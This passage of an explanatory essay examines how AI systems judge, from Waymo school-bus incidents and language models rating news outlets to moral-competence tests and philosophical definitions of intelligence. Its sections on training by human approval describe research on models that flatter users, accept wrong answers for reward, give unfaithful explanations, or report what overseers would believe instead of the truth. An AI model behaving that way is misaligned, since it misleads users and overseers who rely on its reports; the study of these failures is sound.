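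That cannot explain an incident on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo taxi stopped for a bus on the other side of a wide street in Austin. The taxi sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the vehicle. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

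The question shows that the software treated a school bus with active signals as a possibility, but it doesn't show why the software needed help to decide. The human assistant made the recognition mistake. The taxi had been right to stop, but it then acted on the wrong answer. The November fix would not necessarily have helped here, because the cause in the recall report was a wrong judgement about blocking the bus.

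Austin had counted 24 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses by mid-January (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The NTSB is investigating another on 25 March (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

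Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had also met with the Austin school district to collect data on different patterns of bus lights (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). This suggests that Waymo thought its software could get better at recognising the signals, but it doesn't establish that poor recognition caused any particular incident.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and the regulator has yet to determine their causes. It is therefore not publicly known whether recognition or judgement failed in the incidents as a whole.

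The counts alone also don't show whether the taxis pass stopped school buses more often than human drivers do. Knowing that would require the number of stopped buses the taxis encountered, which the regulator, NHTSA, requested from Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

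## Judging credibility and moral situations

Someone who doubts a sorter's answer about a photograph can usually check the vehicle itself. Whether it has an engine and seats doesn't depend on what the person who labelled the picture believed. Nobody can check in the same way whether a news outlet is "reliable" or an action is "wrong". These labels record judgements, and there may be no physical fact that would prove a judgement mistaken.

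Credibility ratings rest partly on facts and partly on judgement. Journalists at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, assess each site on nine criteria, listed in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. Whether a site discloses its owners is a fact, but deciding whether it handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly takes judgement. NewsGuard also had to decide how much each criterion counts towards a score from 0 to 100, and researchers usually treat 60 or more as "reliable". With slightly different weights, a site could drop from 62 to 58 and lose that label without changing at all. Still, *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* found that different sets of expert ratings largely agree, so the ratings are not arbitrary.

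Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts independent of what people think. Even if there are none, the criterion a program uses to match people's answers still matters. Two judges may both call an outlet unreliable, one because it never corrects its errors and the other because it writes a lot about vaccines, but they will disagree about a careful medical news site.

### How six language models rated news outlets

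In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (*PNAS*, 2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues had six language models label 2,286 news outlets "reliable" or "unreliable". The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, received the text of each outlet's homepage, with no examples and no definition of reliability. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the outlets as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable.

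The models correctly labeled 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did less well on reliable outlets, with GPT-4o mini calling 32% of them unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Loru and colleagues also compared the answers with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service, for 916 of the outlets. The models were often more than 90% accurate for outlets with high or low credibility. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable, but a task with only two labels has no right answer for these.

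Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so the models also reject legitimate right-leaning outlets that use some of the same words. They don't think the errors show a partisan preference.

Each model also gave keywords to explain its rating. Those for reliable outlets often referred to neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, while those for unreliable outlets often included "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias". The words that models marked as decisive on unreliable homepages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Loru and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on associations between words instead of applying standards as experts do. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion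 of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces verification.

Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the paper's authors, goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, writing that models often match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". The keywords can't establish this, because it is a claim about what causes the ratings.

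### What would reveal the criterion

A model generates both its rating and its keywords as text. The keyword "misinformation" hardly explains a rating of "unreliable", because the two mean nearly the same thing. "Trump" might be on the list because the name lowered the rating, or only because unreliable sites print it more often. Loru and colleagues themselves call the keywords "indirect evidence".

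Another of their tests is more informative because it changed what the models received. They gave the models only an outlet's web address and compared the results by F1 score, which combines how many of a model's positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, and GPT scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models can therefore reach much of their agreement with experts without reading any of the outlet's journalism. This doesn't prove that they ignore other information when they have it, just as recognising objects from a strip of border didn't prove that the image networks ignore the rest of the image.

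Judging an outlet by its name may also be reasonable, because its reputation is based on years of reporting rather than the one day shown on its homepage. The models may have learned that reputation from text written by people who did check the reporting.

To find out what drives a rating, a researcher has to change one thing and keep the rest the same:

- Put another outlet's name above the same article. If the rating follows the name, the model relies on reputation.
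- Replace "deep state" with a neutral phrase but keep the claims and the sources. If the rating rises, the wording mattered.
- Remove the sources and the corrections policy but keep the tone and vocabulary. If the rating doesn't fall, the model is probably not applying the experts' standards.
- Change the network's internal state during the calculation and see whether the rating changes with it.

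#### Swapping the masthead

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tried the first and last of these on vision-language models. They made screenshots of six news articles on uncontroversial topics and changed only the name at the top. They then asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and calculated

score = log(P(yes) ÷ P(no))

For the same articles, the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave an average score of 6.32 with the name of the *New York Times* and −4.59 with that of the *National Enquirer*. "Yes" was about 556 times as probable as "no" with the *Times*, and "no" was about 98 times as probable as "yes" with the *Enquirer*. The model's order of the eight outlets was close to that of Media Bias/Fact Check (correlation 0.88), but it rated the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while the rating service ranks them the other way round.

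The researchers also wrote well-sourced and suspicious articles about the same facts. A suspicious article under a trusted name still got a positive score, and overall the name had about 1.8 times as much effect as the content. The name of the article's author and the page layout did not override the content in this way.

To look inside the network, Liao and Cao copied its internal state at one layer from a *Daily Mail* screenshot into the calculation for a *National Enquirer* one. They measured the effect as

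transfer = (score after copying − original score) ÷ (donor's score − original score)

where the donor is the *Daily Mail* screenshot. A transfer of 0 means that copying changed nothing, and 1 means that the *Enquirer* page now scored like the *Mail*. The transfer was near zero for the first 60% or so of the layers and then rose sharply to 0.37 at layer 19. The researchers also found a direction in the network's internal numbers that carried the effect. Pushing against it reduced the override by 41%, even for outlets they had not used to find it. This is much better evidence than keywords, because the rating changed when they changed its supposed cause.

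However, the question was about the source, so the name should affect the answer. A person who saw a badly sourced article in a good newspaper might also call the newspaper trustworthy. Liao and Cao agree that most of the model's trust in names is justified. Their results show that the model relies heavily on the name. A question about the article would be a fairer test of whether the model relies on the name too much.

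*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes a similar test for programs that check claims against a set of documents, each labelled for how trustworthy its source is. The test swaps the "high" and "low" labels and leaves every text and source name unchanged. The direction of any change is predictable if all the labels were "high" or "medium", because the swap then lowers trust, but not if the set contains both "high" and "low" labels.

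Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, varied the stated author of 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics and collected 192,000 assessments from four models. The stated author biased the models' assessments.

Different models may also share such preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that when models strongly prefer some sources over others, their rankings are strongly correlated. Agreement among six models about an outlet therefore doesn't amount to six independent judgments, and all six may be repeating claims from their training texts.

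#### Asking a model for its reasons

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led to an answer. A plausible explanation sounds reasonable to people but may not be faithful. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models' explanations of their own answers were often unfaithful.

One way to check a model's explanation of its rating is to ask it for the smallest change to the text that would reverse the rating, make that change, and ask for a new rating. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models easily suggest changes that reverse the answer, but these changes are far larger than necessary. If a model rewrites a whole homepage to make it "reliable", we learn very little about its criterion. When the models aimed for small changes, the answer often stayed the same.

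*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the changes larger models suggested reversed the models' answers more often, and that more of these changes were to passages people also considered important. But one kind of prompt made the explanations look more human and less faithful, so an explanation that resembles an expert's is weak evidence that the model judged like an expert.

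Such explanations can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people who read them were better at predicting a model's answers to changed questions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the tests of faithfulness also have problems. A model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, and removing a comma can change its answer. A researcher who changes an outlet's name should therefore also make some meaningless changes, and count only the effect beyond what those changes produce.

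### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a paper in *Nature* about the same problem in moral judgement. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, the paper's main distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. In the car and bike example, performance concerns the answers, while competence concerns the criterion used to reach them.

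A model trained on thousands of discussions of a moral problem may repeat their usual conclusion. The paper calls this the "facsimile problem", according to *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a press report. A convincing answer could come from moral reasoning or from an imitation of it, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

The proposed tests use new cases that are unlikely to have close counterparts in the training text, and they vary one detail at a time. A competent judge changes its answer only when the detail matters. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if the purpose is to keep a surprise party secret. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday should make no difference. The tests should also vary the format, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether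 it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

This procedure needs someone to decide which details are relevant, and people disagree about that. Haas and colleagues call this the problem of pluralism and suggest that different cultures may need their own tests. A model could then be competent by one culture's standards and not by another's. Some cases are easier, since hardly anyone thinks the day of the week matters. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

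#### Finding what matters in a story

Most existing studies don't test whether a model can pick out what is morally important in a situation. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical abilities of language models, and the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that already point this out. The studies also focused on whether a model's verdict matched a supposedly correct one, although reasonable people can disagree about moral questions.

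In one such scenario, a doctor has enough medicine for only one of two patients, a young child or an elderly person. Every detail in the scenario matters to the decision. A real doctor would also know what the patients were wearing and what the weather was like, and would have to ignore both. Scenarios also often use words like "steal" or "lie", which already contain part of the judgement.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes models look better than they are. In the first experiment, six models and a group of non-experts responded to 12 published scenarios. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs. The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios, with irrelevant details added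 and morally loaded words removed.

The researchers gave each system a skill score, with the human responses at 0. If two systems have scores a and b, the chance that an assessor prefers the first is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(b − a))

The table shows their scores as the chance that an assessor would say a model identified the relevant features better than a person did. A dash means no significant difference from people.

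| | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. In the second, three models did worse at finding the relevant features and two did worse at weighing them. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. The change is real but modest, since even Claude would still win about four comparisons in ten.

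The new scenarios differed from the old ones in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the effects of irrelevant details and unfamiliar stories. Kilov and colleagues also picked the best human response to each scenario, so the human responses were stronger than an average person's. The assessors may have been responding partly to style. Professional philosophers did no better than other people, which could mean that they have no special moral skill, or that the assessors didn't recognise it. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026.

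### People also misreport their reasons

People's stated reasons, like a model's, may be poor evidence of the criterion they used. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

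In later experiments on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then secretly handed them the other one. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The same group used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions. A majority missed at least one of two reversals, and people often argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

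People's judgements also depend on labels. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed news comments to 505 people and told different groups different things about who had written them. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the logic of these fallacious comments at 3.35 when they were labelled as human-written, 2.53 when they were labelled as AI-written, and 2.40 when they had no label. The ratings of three language models hardly changed with the label.

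This finding refutes any general claim that people judge the argument while models judge the label. It doesn't contradict the masthead experiments, since "written by a human" is a different cue from a newspaper's name. It is also a good example of how to compare people and models, because Nahar and colleagues gave both the same comments and made the same change for both.

Loru and colleagues also compared people with a model, mostly by their stated criteria. Fifty people and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash chose and ranked criteria for judging Italian news sites, and both put factual accuracy first. Loru and colleagues think this probably reflects deliberation in people and learned word associations in the model, but the rankings alone can't show that.

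The model usually ranked transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, while the people often ranked it last and cared more about tone and writing. NewsGuard's criteria include ownership, so the model's stated criteria were closer to the experts' in this respect. Its ratings were also closer to the experts' than those of the people, who called reliable and unreliable sites reliable about equally often.

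Neither models nor people can be relied on to explain how they judge, but that doesn't mean they judge in the same way. Researchers can't use people's explanations as the standard for human criteria, so they have to measure the criteria of both models and people by changing the cases and seeing how the judgments change. They also have to say which people they mean, since the 50 volunteers and NewsGuard's journalists evidently judged by different criteria.

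### Training on human approval

The developers of language models also use human judgements to train them. In a common method, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A program then learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices, often with the same formula that Kilov and colleagues used for moral skill:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

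Further training then makes the model more likely to give answers with high scores.

The developers want r to measure how good an answer is. But if the raters are always right, "what is good" and "what raters would call good" fit their choices equally well. The same underdetermination arose with cars and bikes, and it gets worse when the raters make predictable mistakes. Suppose they prefer a smooth answer with an error they can't detect in 30 of 1,000 comparisons. A score for true quality would predict 970 of their choices, while a score for what they would approve of could predict all 1,000.

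A model doesn't always learn the rule that fits best, because training also favours simple rules. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's faulty answers but avoided some of the faults. Similarly, a model may learn "true" from imperfect ratings if that is a simpler concept for it than "what this rater believes". Systematic errors are harder to avoid. For example, if raters like to hear that they are right, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that earns a lot of approval.

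#### Smiles and happiness

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that would first learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then have human happiness as their goal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained on smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would certainly not confuse these with people.

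Yudkowsky answered in 2008 by describing what he called the fallacy of magical categories. He agreed that a machine could tell a molecule from a face. But the training pictures would show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, and no molecular smiley faces, so both "smiling people" and "anything shaped like a smile" would fit these pictures. People reject the second because of what they value, and the pictures would not show those values. For instance, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether it is right to switch off someone's life support, because nobody had to decide that then.

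Part of this argument looks dated now that language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A model asked whether molecular smiley faces count as human happiness will readily answer no, so simple words convey much more of their human meaning to a machine than the argument suggests.

Defenders of the argument reply that knowing what people mean is different from caring about it. A machine that only wanted high ratings would give the same answer, because raters would like it. Critics respond that training a model with ratings doesn't necessarily make it *want* ratings. The answer about smiley faces can't settle this, because both sides would predict it.

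#### Two ways to report what happened

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described a similar problem, how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check. It called this "eliciting latent knowledge". Harris and colleagues summarise the two kinds of reporter that training might produce. A direct translator reports what the system's internal model represents. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they can see.

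Suppose a system monitors a car park by video and sound, and has learned to follow events by sound better than any person could. Raters who see only the video grade its answers to the question "Is the car still there?"

| What happened | What raters see | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stayed | A car | Yes | Yes |
| A thief drove it away | An empty space | No | No |
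| A thief drove it away and left a life-size photograph of it | A car | No | Yes |

The two reporters agree in the first two cases. In the third, the raters would mark the translator wrong and the simulator right. Adding more cases like the third to the training set would therefore favour the simulator, unless somebody checked the car park and corrected the labels.

Harris and colleagues tested a partial remedy by telling a model during training how reliable its evaluator was. The model saw a one-digit sum with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Correcting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Accepting it earned s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the user could mislead the evaluator. When s was 1.3, the model got more reward for agreeing with a mistake than for correcting it. The prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After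 training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, a case that never appeared in training.

The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. Its overall accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for the other model. But the model learned to use the description properly in only six of the nine training runs.

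This shows that a model can learn to separate the truth from what an evaluator would accept, and can go by the truth in a new situation. But the task was easier than the car park in one crucial way, because the researchers knew the right answer to every sum, and the reward favoured that answer whenever s was below 1.

Their other experiment was closer to judging news. They trained a model on politically slanted writing, with a description of the slant in each prompt, and then asked it for unbiased writing. Its writing was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the descriptions and 82.0% for the original model, before any training on the slanted texts. The researchers couldn't check even-handedness against a known answer, as they could a sum, so they used another language model as the judge. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote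 the training texts, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured a familiar style.

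## Whether a pattern classifier counts as intelligent

Whether the car-bike sorter counts as intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several. Two people who agree on everything the sorter does can still disagree about this if they define the word differently, and no further experiment on the sorter would settle their disagreement.

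### Conversation

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss. He remarked that if the answer depended on how people normally use the words, an opinion poll could settle it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he therefore replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

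The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, an addition and a chess problem. The sorter can't receive such questions, since its only input is a picture, and it can only answer "car" or "bike". If the interrogator could only send ordinary street photographs and ask "car or bike?", he would have trouble telling the sorter from a person. The test is hard because he can follow up on any answer. Turing compares it to an oral exam, which can reveal whether a student understands a poem or has learnt about it "parrot fashion".

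The sorter fails the test, but that doesn't prove it lacks intelligence. Turing admitted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine could fail the test, as a dog would.

### Beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The first is to apply the laws of physics to it. The second is to assume that it works as its designer intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. The third, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent and ask what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. People do this when they expect a chess computer to take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win. On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs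 and desires, and there is no further fact to discover.

The intentional stance doesn't help someone predict this sorter's answers. If she assumes that it wants to label pictures correctly and can see what they show, she will be right about ordinary photographs but wrong about a car photographed with a tilted camera. She can predict both the right answers and the mistakes by calculating the weighted sum, which takes a minute with a pocket calculator. Saying that the sorter believes anything with many horizontal lines is a car only restates the formula.

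The computer scientist John McCarthy was more willing to ascribe beliefs to machines. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) argues that doing so is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. On this account, even a thermostat can have beliefs. The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had. According to a passage from Searle's book quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, too cold or just right.

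By the same reasoning, the sorter can have two beliefs, "this is a car" and "this is a bike". McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, without a general concept of mind, so he could say the sorter has these beliefs without calling it intelligent. He also thought such descriptions were most useful for things whose structure people know little about. Nobody can work out a large language model's next move by hand from its weights, so saying "it expects the guard to turn left" may well be the best available way to predict what GPT-6 Astra does in a maze game.

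### Goals in many environments

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that gives every agent a number. It measures how well the agent achieves goals across all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with a new observation and a reward.
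- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

The sorter does well in an environment that shows it street photographs and rewards correct labels. But even the shortest program that produces realistic streets would be enormous. If it took a million bits, this environment would have a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), and the sorter's one skill would add practically nothing to its score. In simpler environments, its two answers are arbitrary actions. If an environment rewarded one action more than the other, the sorter might pick the better one by luck, but it would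 never learn to prefer it. So it scores above zero, but lower than a very simple program that repeats whichever action has earned the most reward.

No one can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, much as the simplicity of "green" and "grue" depended on which word one started with.

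Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments, but add that the system must do so by using information. They reject any single scale because reducing intelligence to one number requires deciding how much each goal and environment counts, and equally plausible weights can give very different results. In their view, a system has many separate abilities, and it is more general the more kinds of goals and environments it can handle.

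Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that even the simplest thing that uses information to achieve goals will succeed in some environments. A program that sorts pictures of cars from pictures of bikes would then have a very small and narrow intelligence, if it has a goal. One could object that only the program's owner has the goal of sorting pictures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that the makers of AI systems impose the systems' goals, but they don't treat this as a reason to deny that the systems are intelligent.

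### Learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill. With enough data or enough hand-written rules, a developer can reach almost any level of skill at one task, and the result may be useless for the next one. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its technical details, his formula is roughly an average over many tasks of

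skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts the task, and experience is what it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test situations differ from those the training prepared the system for. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, but one needs 10 examples and the other needs 1,000, the first is more intelligent.

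Chollet also distinguished between a learning system and the program it produces, which he called a skill program. The trained sorter is a skill program. Its weights no longer change, so it acquires no new skills and has no intelligence in this sense, even if it labels every picture correctly.

The procedure that trained the classifier is a better candidate for intelligence than the classifier itself. Given other labelled pictures, the same support vector machine can learn to tell people from lamp posts. But it needs a few hundred examples, as well as prior knowledge in the form of edge directions supplied by a programmer. The usual test photographs also closely resemble the training ones, so the generalisation difficulty is near zero. It would score higher if it could learn from upright cars and then recognise tilted ones, but it can't.

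Chollet's definition implies that a doctor who can no longer form lasting memories has little or no intelligence, because she acquires few or no new skills. Yet it would be odd to say she had lost all her intelligence if she still makes excellent diagnoses. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) from fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new kinds of problems). Chollet's formula mainly measures fluid intelligence, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel count both.

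### The machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) argues that a machine could answer any question as sensibly as a person and still have no intelligence, and he describes how such a machine would work.

Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists every one in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds every conversation on the list that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When he types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour ends.

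The machine has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator might type. Block nevertheless says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, but is copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that behaving sensibly in every possible conversation isn't enough for intelligence, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He calls this doctrine psychologism.

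Block doesn't require a machine to work like a human brain to count as intelligent. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because their minds worked differently from ours. His argument rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up replies that somebody else has written.

#### Could it exist?

One objection is that the list would be too long. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that a conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he needs only a machine that could exist without contradiction. The claim that intelligence is the capacity for sensible conversation is about the concept of intelligence, so an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it.

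The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon suggested a better answer when they wrote that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion. One could then define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an explosive search. Block answers that this definition concedes his point because it includes a condition on what happens inside the system. He adds that human thinking may only postpone the explosion long enough to get through ordinary life, in which case a strict version of the condition would exclude people too.

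Block's reply succeeds against the definition, but in practice the list would be too large to fit in a building. Any machine that does fit in one and converses well on every subject must be doing something other than looking up complete conversations. Good conversation can therefore be strong evidence of intelligence, even if it is not the same thing.

The edge-direction sorter isn't a lookup machine either. A table with an answer for every 64-by-128-pixel picture with 256 brightness levels would need about 10^19,728 entries. The HOG version of the sorter uses 3,780 weights and a constant, and it labels pictures nobody anticipated. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies stored labels, is closer to Block's machine.

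Block thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps general principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits he can't say much more about it. The sorter differs from the lookup machine, but its single weighted sum is surely not rich enough to make it intelligent.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to match the characters by shape and find which ones to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle says the man still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program also handles symbols only by their form, so it has nothing that the man lacks. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

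This goes much further than Block's argument. Block objected to one very crude program, but the rulebook in the room can contain any program, including one that learns and plans.

According to the systems reply, the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes, not to the man alone. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would then contain a second system that does understand Chinese, without his being aware of it. This is hard to refute by asking the man, because the defenders never claimed that *he* would understand.

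According to the robot reply, the symbols would have meaning if the program controlled a robot that could see and handle the things they stand for. Searle replied that the robot's camera would only send more symbols to the man in the Chinese room, who could move the robot's arm without knowing it had one. Supporters of the robot reply think the man's ignorance doesn't matter, because a symbol means "car" through its causal connection with cars.

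A person can run the car-bike sorter by hand. She calculates the score from the 3,780 numbers, then raises a red card if it is positive and a blue card if it is negative. She doesn't need to know that the numbers came from a picture.

Neither reply gives much reason to think that the sorter understands what a car is. The whole system of woman, weights and cards still contains no information about driving or passengers. If the red card opened the barrier of a car park, it would have a causal connection with real cars, but also with any patch of sea that came into view. Searle and most of his critics could therefore agree that the sorter doesn't understand what a car is, while disagreeing about whether some other program could.

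### Looking for understanding inside a network

Block thought that internal processing matters but couldn't say much about which kinds are good enough. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) try to identify them using experiments on the insides of networks. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts or facts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding.

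At the lowest level, a network has a single internal feature for many appearances of the same thing. Researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes.

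At the next level, the network connects such features into facts and tracks changes. For example, one network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read from its internal values which pieces belonged to the current player and which to the opponent. When they altered this internal record, the network made moves that were legal only on the altered board. The Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues tested gave less encouraging results. Beckmann and Queloz report that the tracking becomes less reliable near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler tricks are then good enough.

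#### From a memorised table to a rule

At the highest level, a network finds a principle that connects many facts. In the clearest example, researchers trained a small network to add numbers that start again from 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. So 55 + 71 makes 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. The network first memorised the sums in its training set and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through that set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

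The researchers found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle on a circle and to add the angles, using formulas such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Going past 112 then needs no extra step, because the angle continues round the circle. On a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as high as the answer itself, so the network used five circles that turn at different speeds. Only the right answer scored high on all five. The network switched from memorising answers to using the rule only if training penalised large weights, as it does for a support vector machine.

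This is a small, real version of Block's distinction. Early and late in training, the network gave the same correct answers to sums it had already seen, but it recalled them at first and calculated them later. The difference also showed in its behaviour, because the memorised table failed on new sums. That test would not expose Block's imaginary machine, because its table contains every answer.

By these standards, the edge sorter has at most a trace of the lowest level. It gives many different cars a positive score, which is a little like having one feature for all of them. But it also gives the sea a positive score, and nothing connects its "car" with wheels, roads or anything else. Beckmann and Queloz think a single language model uses shallow tricks for some tasks and general rules for others, so they don't claim that language models always work at the highest level. We have to check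 which mechanism produced a particular answer.

#### When the mechanism is known

Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that when people behave cleverly, their intelligence is the only available explanation. When language models do, he says the explanation is that their designers built them to predict text by statistical optimisation. He thinks this explains their behaviour fully, so there is no reason to attribute understanding or intelligence to them as well.

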